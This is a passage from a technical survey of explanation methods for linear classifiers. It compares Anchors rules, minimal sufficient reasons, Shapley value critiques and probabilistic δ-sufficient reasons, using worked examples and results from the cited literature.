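If two words both have positive points, a rule that fixes the one with more points is at least as precise as an otherwise identical rule that fixes the other. If the coin keeps the word that is not fixed, both rules produce the same copy. If it deletes that word, the first rule's copy has the higher score. So no rule of a given length is more precise than the one that fixes the occurrences with the most points, although other rules may equal it.

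The normal approximation can violate this order, because fixing any word also lowers the variance. Suppose a document has 32 favourable words worth about 1 point each, one unfavourable word worth −10, and an intercept of 0. The approximate precision is 0.983 with the unfavourable word fixed and 0.978 with a favourable one fixed, so the search would select the unfavourable word. The exact precisions are 0.975 and 0.993, respectively. The published proof does not account for this case, and the theorem needs the further condition that no single negative word dominates the variance.

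Anchors orders words differently from gradient times input and text LIME. Gradient times input gives word j the score w_j v_j m_j, and text LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to the same product. Both therefore rank a word that adds 2 points per occurrence and occurs three times above a word that adds 5 points and occurs once. Anchors selects the 5-point word first because it fixes occurrences one at a time.

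### Logistic regression on real reviews

Lopardo and colleagues tested the predicted order on logistic regressions with accuracies between 85% and 88%, trained on three collections of reviews. They ran the default software ten times on each review that the model classified as positive and compared each rule with the same number of top words by points. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity, first for all these reviews and then for those where the model was less confident.

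| Reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positive predictions | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Probability below 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Probability below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Two four-word rules that share two words have a similarity of 0.33. On all Yelp and IMDB reviews, then, the theory does not predict the default rules well.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the gap to ties. When a prediction is easy, many short rules pass the threshold. The exhaustive version picks the most precise one, but the default software omits this step and in effect chooses among the rules at random.

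Ties arise in the invented review if the intercept is 0 instead of −1.5, which raises the score to 5.1. No single word reaches a precision of 0.95, but any two of "delicious", "great" and "friendly" have a precision of exactly 1, so even the exhaustive version must choose among the three pairs at random. The normal approximation still ranks the pairs, giving them precisions of 0.9998, 0.980 and 0.953.

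The tie explanation fits the steady rise in similarity as the confident predictions drop out. It may not be the whole explanation, since similarity on IMDB reaches only 0.59 even for the least confident group. Lopardo and colleagues also report that Anchors is less stable on longer documents. Another of their experiments supports the predicted order more directly. Lowering the intercept of a trained classifier step by step made the predictions harder and the rules longer, and new words entered the rules in the order of their points.

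Rules become long and less useful close to the decision boundary. In an example Ribeiro and colleagues give from income data, the predicted probability was 0.57 and the rule needed nine of the twelve features. They suggest a LIME explanation may be preferable in such cases.

### Unused words that appear and required words that vanish

The exhaustive version has the dummy property, which means its rules leave out words that the model ignores. Fixing such a word does not change the precision, so the rule is shorter and just as precise without it.

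The default software does not have this property. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of 0 in a logistic regression and ran Anchors 100 times on one review. The word appeared in four of the ten most frequent rules. They attribute this to the search procedure, but note that even the exhaustive search lacks the property when it uses sampled precisions.

This can happen with the invented review with an intercept of 0. "Delicious" has a precision of 0.9375, and so does "delicious" together with the unused word "food". An unlucky sample can put the first rule below the threshold and the second above it. The exhaustive version would still choose "delicious" and "great", which together have a precision of 1, but the default software doesn't enforce this.

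Lopardo and colleagues also found that a rule can omit a word the model requires. Their model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". Suppose "good" occurs once and "very" four times. A rule that fixes only "good" fails when all four copies of "very" are removed, which happens with probability 1/16. Its precision is 0.9375, so the rule must also include "very". With a fifth "very", the probability falls to 1/32 and the precision rises to 0.969, so "good" is enough and the rule omits "very". The default software behaved as predicted in most of 100 runs.

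That model is an if-then rule, but a linear classifier can behave the same way. Suppose "good" has a weight of 10, "very" has a weight of 1, and the intercept is −10.5. A review with one "good" is positive only if it also contains "very", and the precisions are the same as before.

The rule is correct by its own definition, because 97% of the copies stay positive. But a reader would infer that "good" alone is enough, although a review with one "good" and no "very" is negative. Deleting all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would prevent this, since "very" would then be missing from half of the copies however often it occurred.

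### Applying a rule to other inputs

A text rule's precision describes shortened copies of one review. It does not cover reviews with additional words, which can reverse the decision.

Suppose each feature in the five-feature example marks the presence of a word. The review then contains words 1, 4 and 5, worth 5, 2 and −1 points. Anchors returns words 1 and 4, with a precision of 1. Adding word 3, worth −3 points, changes the decision. If words 2, 3 and 5 each appear independently with probability 1/2, the rule's precision is only 5/8. A sufficient reason must allow for such additions, so it includes the absence of word 3.

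Two rules can contradict each other. With the original intercept of −1.5, the review "delicious but slow and noisy" scores −1.6, so the model labels it negative. Its only valid two-word rule is "slow" and "noisy", which has a precision of 1. The longer invented review also contains both words, but the model labels it positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues considered it possible but unlikely that overlapping rules would make opposite predictions. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated their experiments on tabular data and found such rules for all three datasets and all four types of model, most often for logistic regression and least often for random forests.

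For tabular data, Anchors draws the features outside the rule from real rows, so precision should carry over better to new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on logistic regressions for income, reoffending and loan defaults. They simulated users who applied each rule to every new case that satisfied it, and these users predicted the model's decision correctly in 95.6%, 95.8% and 99.7% of those cases. Simulated users who applied LIME's explanations to every new case were right in 81.0%, 76.6% and 80.2%.

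They also simulated users who relied on LIME only when its predicted probability was high enough to match the precision of Anchors.

| Share of new cases covered | Income | Reoffending | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 10.7% | 6.8% | 28.6% |
| LIME with a tuned cutoff | 21.6% | 17.3% | 12.2% |

On two of the three datasets, the linear explanation of a linear model covered at least twice as many cases as anchors did. Real users could not reproduce this result, because Ribeiro and colleagues tuned the cutoff on the test data.

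### Do repeated runs give the same rule?

Several experiments found that Anchors often returns different rules for the same input, although none of them used a linear text classifier:

- *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) ran Anchors ten times per input on tabular data. The features in its rules overlapped less between runs than those of LORE, a competing method based on local decision trees, for every dataset and model.
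- Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, explained a random forest trained on Compas, a dataset about reoffending. Anchors returned about seven different rules per person on average, without any change to the input.
- Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, ran Anchors five times per document on neural detectors. Agreement between runs was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME scored 0.14 and SHAP 0.70. To keep the computation feasible, they lowered the threshold to 0.75 and limited the number of copies, which may have made Anchors less stable.

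On a linear classifier, part of this variation would remain even with unlimited sampling. In the invented review with an intercept of 0, three rules tie, so two runs of the exhaustive version return the same rule only a third of the time, and the average Jaccard similarity between their rules is 0.56. Similarly, more sampling cannot determine the order of equally important features in LIME.

Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*, part of the documentation for a popular explanation toolbox, describes an option to fix the random seed. With the seed fixed, the software returns the same rule every time, but the user does not learn that other rules were equally good.

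Amoukou and Brunel suggest reporting how often each feature appears across all the minimal rules. In the tied review, "delicious", "great" and "friendly" each appear in two of the three pairs, so each would get 2/3. These scores would show that no single word is indispensable, but a user would need the rules to see that any two are enough.

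## The smallest set of features that guarantees a linear decision

Unlike an Anchors rule, a sufficient reason guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. For a linear classifier, a greedy algorithm finds the smallest sufficient reason, and a person can run it by hand if the model is small.

### The greedy algorithm

If an input is in class 1, its score is also its margin, the amount by which the score can fall before the decision changes. The algorithm compares this margin with the damage that free features could do:

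1. For each feature, compute its loss, the most by which the score could fall if the feature took another value. A feature that already has its worst value has a loss of 0.
2. Add up the losses. The sum is how far the score could fall if every feature were free.
3. Fix the feature with the largest loss and subtract that loss from the sum. Repeat with the next largest until the remaining sum is no larger than the margin.

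For a yes/no feature, the loss is the contribution score s_j, or 0 if s_j is negative. The five-feature example therefore has losses of 5, 0, 3, 2 and 0, and its margin is 1.

| Features fixed | Loss still possible | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | −9 |
| 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 1, 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |

The smallest sufficient set is {1, 3, 4}. It is also the only subset-minimal sufficient reason, because letting any one of these three features vary could shift the score by more than the margin and flip the decision.

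Fixing a feature removes its possible loss from the sum, so no set of k features removes more than the k features with the largest losses. If fixing those k features leaves too much possible loss, so does fixing any other k. The algorithm stops at the first k that works, so no smaller set can work.

Computing the losses and going through the list each take time proportional to the number of features n. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, so it accounts for most of the running time when n is large.

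Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, proved this result by starting from any smallest set and replacing its features one at a time with the greedy choices, which never makes the guarantee fail. They also point out that the task resembles a knapsack problem, in which one must reach a required total value using items with the smallest total size. Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but this one is easy because every feature adds the same amount to the size. If a user wanted some features to count more than others, perhaps because they are harder to understand, the problem would again be NP-hard in general.

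### Numerical features and naive Bayes

The algorithm also works for numerical features with lower and upper limits. The worst value is the lower limit if the weight is positive and the upper limit otherwise. The rule can then state an inequality such as "income is at least $60,000", since a higher income would only help. For a feature with several categories, the loss is the points for the present category minus the points for the worst one.

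Naive Bayes fits the same pattern because its log-odds are a sum of one term per feature. In an example from Marques-Silva and colleagues, a model predicts whether a radio listener is young or older from which of four stations the listener likes. Before any evidence, the chance of "young" is 10%, so the log-odds start at −2.20.

| Station | Listener likes it? | Log-odds added | Log-odds if the answer were reversed | Loss |
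|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.46 | −2.97 | 6.42 |
| 2 | no | 2.94 | −2.94 | 5.89 |
| 3 | yes | −2.83 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | no | 1.16 | −1.32 | 2.48 |

The log-odds are 2.53, so the model predicts "young". If stations 1 and 2 are fixed, changing the other features can lower the log-odds by at most 2.48, which is not quite enough to change the prediction. The smallest sufficient reason is that the listener likes station 1 and dislikes station 2. For listeners who fit this rule, the model's probability of "young" can be as low as 51%.

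### Listing every minimal reason

An input can have many subset-minimal sufficient reasons. Marques-Silva and colleagues list them all by going through the features in order of decreasing loss and branching on whether to fix or free each one. A branch ends as soon as the fixed features guarantee the decision. Every set found this way is subset-minimal. The last feature fixed has the smallest loss in the set, and the set did not guarantee the decision without it, so removing any other member would also break the guarantee.

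The algorithm also abandons a branch when fixing all the remaining features would not be enough. If the five-feature model had an intercept of −3, its margin would rise to 3. The search would fix features 1 and 3 and report {1, 3}, then free feature 3, fix feature 4 and report {1, 4}. Without feature 1, the score could fall by at least 5, which is more than the margin, so the search would stop there. Because the algorithm never explores a branch without a solution, the time between one reason and the next is at most log-linear in the number of features, so it has what computer scientists call polynomial delay.

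The full list of minimal reasons can be very long, even when an algorithm produces it with polynomial delay. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a model with 1,000 yes/no features and a threshold of 1,250, in which the first feature has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have a weight of 1. When all the features equal 1, every minimal reason consists of the first feature and any 250 of the others, so there are about 10^242 of them.

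Marques-Silva and colleagues tested their program on naive Bayes classifiers for 37 public datasets. They asked for up to a million reasons for each of 94,174 predictions and found about 29,200 on average. The search took 0.23 seconds on average and never more than 12.

The best earlier exact method, STEP, first compiles the classifier into a logical diagram, which can take exponential time and memory. Compilation finished within two hours and 32 gigabytes for only 9 of the 37 classifiers. On those nine, STEP's enumeration was 4 to 20 times slower than the new program, excluding compilation time.

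Computing a single sufficient reason took at most a few tens of microseconds, compared with an average of 1.55 seconds for an Anchors rule and 99.58 seconds for a SHAP explanation. The SHAP time is a poor measure of how long Shapley values need to take for a linear model, because software with access to the weights can compute the Shapley values of the log-odds directly.

The researchers also used the full lists of minimal reasons to judge the two heuristic methods, Anchors and SHAP. They counted how often each feature appeared in the lists and checked whether each method picked the most frequent ones. Both usually did, but in more than 2,000 cases the Anchors rule contained none of them. Marques-Silva and colleagues call this measure heuristic, and it can be misleading. In the earlier model 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 ≥ 2, with the minimal reasons {1} and {2, 3}, each feature appears once, although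 feature 1 guarantees the decision by itself.

### Decision trees and neural networks

The greedy proof requires each feature's loss to be independent of the other features, and decision trees break this condition. Suppose a tree splits on feature 1, then returns the value of feature 2 if feature 1 is 1 and the value of feature 3 if it is 0. For an input of all ones, {1, 2} and {2, 3} are sufficient but {1, 3} is not. Fixing feature 3 therefore helps when feature 2 is already fixed but not when feature 1 is, so it has no single loss that the greedy method could use to rank it.

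*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three classes of models with yes/no features, including perceptrons, which the paper defines as linear classifiers.

| Task | Linear classifiers | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a given set is sufficient | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
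| Find a smallest sufficient reason | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Problems that are complete for Σ₂ᵖ would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question in one step. An algorithm must search for a set of features and, for each candidate set, check that no combination of values for the free features changes the class. For decision trees, this check is easy.

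These are worst-case results, and short reasons for trees can often be found. With 30 features, there are about 174,000 sets of at most five, and a computer can check them all quickly. A subset-minimal reason is even easier to find. An algorithm starts with all the features, tries dropping each in turn, and keeps those that the guarantee needs. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) confirms that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees.

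Linear models lose their advantage if the set must work for every input instead of one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* proves that finding such a global set is harder than finding a local one for linear models, while the reverse holds for trees and networks. In the five-feature model, only the full set determines the class of every input. Showing that a feature is globally redundant requires ruling out every combination of the others that would bring the score close enough to the threshold for that feature to matter, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

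### Ranges and margins

The guarantee covers exactly the values that the user declares possible. If a feature has no limits and its weight is not zero, its loss is infinite, so every sufficient reason must fix it. If this is true of every feature, the explanation is the whole input.

Limits that are too wide also lengthen the explanation. Suppose a loan model adds 0.05 points per $1,000 of income and subtracts 0.1 points per $1,000 of debt. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $10,000 has a margin of 3.5. If incomes start at $0 and debts end at $50,000, the largest possible losses are 3 points from income and 4 from debt. "Debt is at most $10,000" then guarantees approval, because the loss from income is smaller than the margin. If some business owners report incomes as low as −$20,000, the loss from income rises to 4, and the rule must state both features, although neither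 the applicant nor the model has changed. When a user takes the limits from the smallest and largest training values, a single extreme record can therefore determine whether the rule needs one feature or both.

A small shift in the margin can have the same effect. In the radio example, lowering the initial chance of "young" from 10% to 9% reduces the log-odds from 2.53 to 2.42. The probability of "young" for this listener falls only from 0.926 to 0.918. But the possible loss of 2.48 from station 4 now exceeds the margin, so the smallest reason grows from two features to three. The order in which the algorithm fixes features is more stable, since it depends only on the losses.

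Requiring certainty also makes sufficient reasons long. In the model with 1,000 features, the smallest reason contains 251 of them, although fixing the first feature alone preserves the decision in more than 99.9999% of random completions. Bassan, Huang and Katz write that sufficient reasons are often criticized for this rigidity.

### Do Shapley values mislead?

Since 2023, a group around Joao Marques-Silva has used sufficient reasons to argue that Shapley values are unsound as explanations. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In the five-feature example, features 2 and 5 are irrelevant, yet with coin-flip features each has a Shapley value of −0.5. Explaining the class label instead of the score still gives each of them about −0.057, so the choice of output scale is not the reason their values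 are nonzero.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists four ways Shapley values can fail. An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero value, an irrelevant feature can have a larger value than a relevant one, a relevant feature can have a value of 0, and an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero value in the same explanation where a relevant one has a value of 0. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that functions with such failures exist for any number of features above two or three.

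The critics argue that irrelevant features should get 0. *Explainability is Not a Game* appeals to Occam's razor, since a rule that names an irrelevant feature is longer than necessary. Another reason is that no minimal set of changes that flips the class contains an irrelevant feature, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. In the five-feature example, flipping feature 1, 3 or 4 alone changes the class, so changing it never requires flipping feature 2 or 5.

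*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a regression tree with two yes/no features that returns 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the tree returns 3/2 if feature 2 is 1 and −1/2 if feature 2 is 0. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 determines the output by itself, yet its Shapley value is 0 and that of feature 2 is 0.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because learning it first raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the Shapley value averages these two changes.

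This cancellation cannot happen for a linear score, because a feature adds the same amount in every order. The result is stronger for coin-flip features, where every relevant feature has a larger Shapley value than every irrelevant one. Suppose feature j is relevant and feature i has at least as large a loss. Some minimal reason contains j. If it also contains i, then i is relevant. If it does not, replacing j with i gives a set that is still sufficient, and this set needs i because the other features were insufficient without j, so i is again relevant. An irrelevant feature therefore has a smaller loss than any relevant one, and the Shapley value of a relevant feature is half its loss.

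The guarantee does not hold when features are ranked by absolute Shapley value, as in SHAP plots. If the fifth weight of the example changes from −1 to −4 and the intercept changes to −2, the score is still 1 and {1, 3, 4} is still the only minimal reason, but feature 5 now has a Shapley value of −2, the second largest in absolute value. The guarantee also fails with other reference points. With the boundary reference (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), features 1 and 4 have Shapley values of zero although both are needed to guarantee the decision. This agrees with initial experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva, in which single reference points caused even more conflicts with relevance.

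The critics respond to the charge that their examples are contrived by arguing that one counterexample refutes a theory and that the conflict also occurs in practice. In two published decision trees, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for 19.7% and 16.8% of inputs. In five decision diagrams built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%.

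Some of these cases look less damaging when examined closely. One of the two trees diagnoses a disease from symptoms such as petechiae, small spots on the skin. It makes the diagnosis for one patient who has no petechiae. Their absence is irrelevant for this patient, but it gets a value of −0.143, larger in magnitude than the 0.045 that two relevant features each get. For other patients, petechiae alone are enough for the diagnosis, so their absence is evidence against it. The negative value reflects evidence that the other symptoms outweighed, as the values for features 2 and 5 do.

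That reading supports another objection, that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can think of no interpretation of Shapley values under which giving a decisive feature a value of 0 would not mislead people. They also quote a promise from earlier work that any feature without influence gets a contribution of 0. Their reply is strong for the regression tree but weaker for a linear score, because the promise concerns features that the model never uses. The model in the example does use feature 5, which changes the class with the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). A bank customer can ignore feature 5 when asking what guaranteed the approval, but not when asking what counted against the application.

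### Corrected scores

The critics want to keep Shapley values. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) apply the same formula to a different game, in which a coalition of features is worth 1 if it is a sufficient reason, minimal or not, and 0 otherwise. Every relevant feature then gets a positive score, and every irrelevant one gets 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions another group's work that uses other indices of voting power.

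The corrected scores address the question about guarantees, but they are unstable because sufficient reasons are. The rows of the table use the same input and the same five-feature model, except for the intercept. The ordinary Shapley values of features 1, 3 and 4 are 2.5, 1.5 and 1 in every row.

| Intercept | Score | Subset-minimal reasons | Corrected scores of features 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
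| −5 | 1 | {1, 3, 4} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| −4 | 2 | {1, 3} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| −3 | 3 | {1, 3}, {1, 4} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| −1 | 5 | {1}, {3, 4} | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| 1 | 7 | {1}, {3} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 2 | 8 | {1}, {3}, {4} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Feature 4 is relevant, then irrelevant, then relevant again, and then the cycle repeats. The corrected scores also leave out direction, so a feature that counts against the decision gets the same 0 as one the model doesn't use.

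They are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited (2025)* points out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers, so no score that respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. This includes linear classifiers whose weights have many digits, because deciding relevance for them amounts to the weighted-vote problem that makes exact Shapley values for probabilities hard to compute. Finding one smallest reason is fast, but confirming that a feature appears in no minimal reason can be slow. When the weights are small whole numbers, the table-building method for credit scorecards works here too. Otherwise, Létoffé and colleagues rely on sampling.

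Létoffé and colleagues compared the corrected scores with SHAP on several types of model, measuring agreement between the top-five lists on a scale from 0 to 1. For logistic regression, the average was between 0.31 and 0.37 on one dataset and between 0.50 and 0.53 on another, depending on whether they ranked SHAP's values by sign or by absolute size. It was 0.84 for a decision tree on the iris data and 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. Their conclusion that the two rankings have essentially no correlation is too strong for the small models. Ties may also lower the figures, since the measure gives half its weight to first place. In the five-feature example, three features tie for first under the corrected scores, while SHAP ranks feature 1 ahead.

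## Sets of features that guarantee a linear decision with high probability

In the model with 1,000 yes/no features, a sufficient reason, which guarantees the decision with certainty, needs 251 of them. Fixing the first feature alone keeps the decision with a probability that Subercaseaux and colleagues put at more than 0.999999, and the true probability is even closer to 1. The decision changes only if fewer than 250 of the other 999 features are on. If each is on independently with probability 1/2, about 500 are on average, with a standard deviation of 16, so the decision changes with a probability below 10^(−54).

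A δ-sufficient reason, which only has to keep the decision with probability at least δ, can leave out the other 250 features.

### Which features to fix

Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier's free features are set by fair coin flips, fixing the features with the highest contribution scores keeps the decision with at least as high a probability as fixing any other set of the same size. The greedy algorithm for guarantees that hold with certainty picks features in the same order.

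The proof uses the same exchange argument as for the order of words in an Anchors rule. Suppose a rule fixes one feature and leaves free another with a larger score. If we swap the two and use the same coin to decide whether the free one flips, the new rule keeps the decision whenever the old one did. Repeating such swaps turns any set of fixed features into the set of the same size with the highest scores.

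The table applies this order to the five-feature example.

| Features fixed | Completions that keep class 1 | Probability | Smallest set for |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 of 32 | 1/4 | δ up to 1/4 |
| 1 | 8 of 16 | 1/2 | δ up to 1/2 |
| 1, 3 | 7 of 8 | 7/8 | δ up to 7/8 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | δ up to 1 |

The next best pair, features 1 and 4, reaches only 5/8. Fixing only features 2 and 5, which count against the decision, lowers the probability from 1/4 to 1/8.

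The first row shows that a low target may require no features. A high target may also require none if most inputs belong to one class. With an intercept of 2 instead of −5, 29 of the 32 possible inputs are in class 1, so the empty set is a 0.9-sufficient reason for each of those 29. The empty set satisfies the definition but gives an applicant no information about their own case, so a user should compare δ with the share of all inputs that get the same decision.

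### Why the exact size is hard to find

Once the features are in order, the only step left is to choose how many to fix, and computing that number exactly is #P-hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues show this by a reduction from the problem of counting the subsets of a list of items that fit into a knapsack of capacity T.

Suppose a linear classifier has one yes/no feature per item, the item sizes as weights, and a threshold of T + 1, where T is the capacity. The input to explain has every feature at 1. If no feature is fixed, a random completion picks a random subset of the items, and the classifier outputs class 1 exactly when that subset does not fit. The smallest δ-sufficient reason is therefore empty exactly when the share of subsets that don't fit is at least δ. With n items, a fast program for computing the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason could find that share by trying about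 n values of δ.

For items of size 1, 2 and 3 and a capacity of 3, three of the eight subsets do not fit. The smallest set is empty for δ up to 3/8 and non-empty above it, so five subsets fit. (The printed proof pairs each subset that fits with the items it leaves out and assumes that those do not fit. This fails for two items of size 1 and a capacity of 1, but counting the subsets that do not fit, as here, repairs the proof.)

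The problem is difficult because such a program must distinguish probabilities that differ by as little as 1/2^n, a precision users don't need. Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who asks for an explanation that holds for 95% of similar applicants and would not mind if it held for 94.9997%. If the weights are small whole numbers, even exact answers are easy to compute, because the table-building method for credit scorecards gives the probability for each number of fixed features.

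### An algorithm with a random target

For general weights, Subercaseaux and colleagues ask for the smallest δ*-sufficient reason for some δ* within ε of the requested δ. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw the target δ* uniformly between δ − ε and δ + ε.
2. Rank the features by contribution score.
3. Fix the top half of the ranking, draw many random completions, and record the share that keep the decision.
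4. If the share is at least δ*, try fewer features. Otherwise try more. Continue by binary search until one number of features remains.
5. Return the set together with δ*.

The search makes an error only if an estimated share falls on the wrong side of the target. With a target of exactly 7/8 in the five-feature example, this would happen about half the time for features 1 and 3, no matter how many completions the program drew. A random target is unlikely to be that close to any of the roughly log d probabilities the search estimates for d features.

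The proof needs every estimate to be accurate to within εγ/log d, where γ controls the chance of failure, which is at most 3γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes

M = (log² d)/(2ε²γ²) · log(2 log d/γ)

completions per step. The running time grows in proportion to d/(ε²γ²), apart from logarithmic factors. Linear models were the first class of models with an efficient algorithm of this kind.

The algorithm is efficient in theory but can be slow in practice. Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that it already takes a lot of computation for 500 features with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives about 300 million completions for each of nine steps.

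Most of that computation goes to a refinement that few users need. Suppose the program keeps the requested δ, estimates each probability to within 0.05, and accepts a set if the estimate is at least δ − 0.05. If each of the nine estimates uses about 1,500 completions, all of them are that accurate with 99% probability. Every accepted set then has a true probability of at least δ − 0.1, and every rejected set has one below δ, so the result is no larger than the smallest δ-sufficient reason. Finding such a set is one of the two uses that Subercaseaux and colleagues propose for their algorithm. The only loss is that the last feature in the set might not raise the probability at all.

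Their other use is to keep a model owner from overstating the guarantee, but accepting a set only if its estimate is at least δ + 0.05 does this with equally little computation.

The random target also makes the explanation vary between runs. In the five-feature example with δ = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, three-quarters of runs draw a target below 7/8 and return features 1 and 3. The other runs add feature 4. Two runs for the same customer therefore give different explanations 37.5% of the time, even with perfect estimates, though each explanation is correct for its own target. Drawing one target and using it for every customer would remove this source of variation without raising any customer's risk of a wrong answer.

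### A slightly higher target can need many more features

A small increase in δ can make the explanation much larger. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that for any two values of δ, there are linear models for which the higher value requires many times more features, and that this ratio can grow almost as fast as the square root of the model's total number of features.

Their construction resembles the 1,000-feature model, but with the threshold close to the average score. For example, suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 5,000 and another 10,000 features with a weight of 1, the threshold is 10,000, and the input is all ones. With the first feature fixed, the decision holds if at least 5,000 of the others are on, which happens with a probability of 0.504. Fixing each further feature raises this probability by less than half a percentage point.

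| Target δ | Size of the smallest set |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 128 |
| 1 | 5,001 |

A user who sees only the set for δ = 0.9 cannot know that one feature would have given a probability of 0.5. Since each set in the ranking contains the one before it, software could show the sequence of probabilities and let the user decide how many features to include.

### Dropping one feature at a time

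To find a subset-minimal set, one can again remove features one by one, as long as the probability stays at or above δ. The result is locally minimal, so no single feature can be removed. For a general model, removing several features at once might still be possible. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes a tree that outputs class 1 unless exactly two of its three yes/no features are 1. For an input of all ones, fixing all three features gives a probability of 1, and dropping any one of them lowers it to 1/2. But fixing none gives 5/8, so for δ = 5/8 all three features can be removed together, although none can be removed alone.

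Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, a locally minimal set can't contain a smaller set that also qualifies. Suppose a qualifying set does contain a smaller one. If one of the extra features in the larger set has a negative or zero score, removing it doesn't lower the probability. If all the extra features have positive scores, adding all but one of them to the smaller set doesn't lower the probability either. In both cases, the larger set still qualifies without one of its features, so it isn't locally minimal.

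This argument holds for any product distribution, in which features are independent but each may have its own probability of being 1. However, a subset-minimal set may not be the smallest. For δ = 1/2 in the five-feature example, features 3 and 4 together reach exactly 1/2 and neither can be removed, yet feature 1 alone reaches 1/2.

### Features with unequal probabilities

The ranking by contribution score can fail when some features are more likely to flip than others. Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for owning a home, subtracts 3 for a past default, and approves anyone who scores at least 2. An applicant owns a home and has never defaulted. Among all applicants, 10% own a home and 10% have defaulted, independently of each other.

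The absence of a default has a larger contribution score than home ownership, 3 against 2. But if the explanation fixes the absence of a default, approval still requires a home, which a random applicant has with probability 0.1. If the explanation fixes home ownership instead, the probability of approval is 0.9. With an approval threshold of 0 points, fixing the absence of a default guarantees approval, while fixing home ownership still gives a probability of 0.9.

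Subercaseaux and colleagues write that their ordering also holds whenever all features are 1 with the same probability. The lender's model is a counterexample, since each of its features is 1 with probability 0.1. The exchange argument instead requires every free feature to have the same probability of differing from its value in the input. Both conditions hold when the features are fair coin flips.

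The ranking still works between two helpful features if one has both the larger score and the higher chance of flipping. The difficulty is comparing a large but unlikely loss with a small but likely one. Subercaseaux and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for unequal probabilities, and the question appears unsettled. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) still name the 2025 algorithm as the main positive result they know of.

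The gap matters because real yes/no features are rarely balanced. If each of the 999 minor features in the opening example were on with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, fixing the first feature would preserve the decision only about half the time. A probability of 0.999999 under coin flips is therefore weak evidence about actual applicants.

### Decision trees and neural networks

For linear models, the features are easy to choose but the probability is hard to compute. The opposite is true for decision trees. A program can compute the exact probability for any set by adding up the leaves, but Arenas and colleagues proved that, for every fixed δ, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest δ-sufficient reason unless P = NP. Even subset-minimal sets are hard to find when δ is part of the input, although they are easy to find when δ = 1.

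Sampling works for linear models because an approximate probability is good enough. It doesn't help with trees, where the difficulty is searching for the features. Subercaseaux and colleagues cite a result by Kozachinskiy that rules out even useful approximations of the smallest set. Unless there are unexpectedly fast algorithms for logical satisfiability, any polynomial-time method for trees with d features sometimes returns sets almost d times larger than necessary.

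Arenas and colleagues identify two exceptions. Both problems become easy if each subtree shares at most a fixed number of features with the rest of the tree. Subset-minimal sets are also easy to find for monotone trees, in which changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the class from 1 to 0, because each feature always helps or always hurts the decision, as in linear models. Arenas and colleagues could also use satisfiability solvers to solve the general problems on practical trees.

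For neural networks, finding a smallest δ-sufficient reason is NP^PP-hard. The problem combines a search over sets of features with a counting problem for each set.

### Sets that work for the average input

Bassan and colleagues show in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that some of these difficulties disappear if the explanation covers the whole model instead of one input. They draw a random input, keep its values on a set of features, and redraw the rest. The set is a global δ-sufficient reason if the probability that the class stays the same, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ.

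In the five-feature model with coin flips, a quarter of inputs are in class 1, so two random inputs have the same class with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625, which is the value of the empty set. Fixing feature 1 raises the value to 0.75, features 1 and 3 to 0.89, and features 1, 3 and 4 to 0.91.

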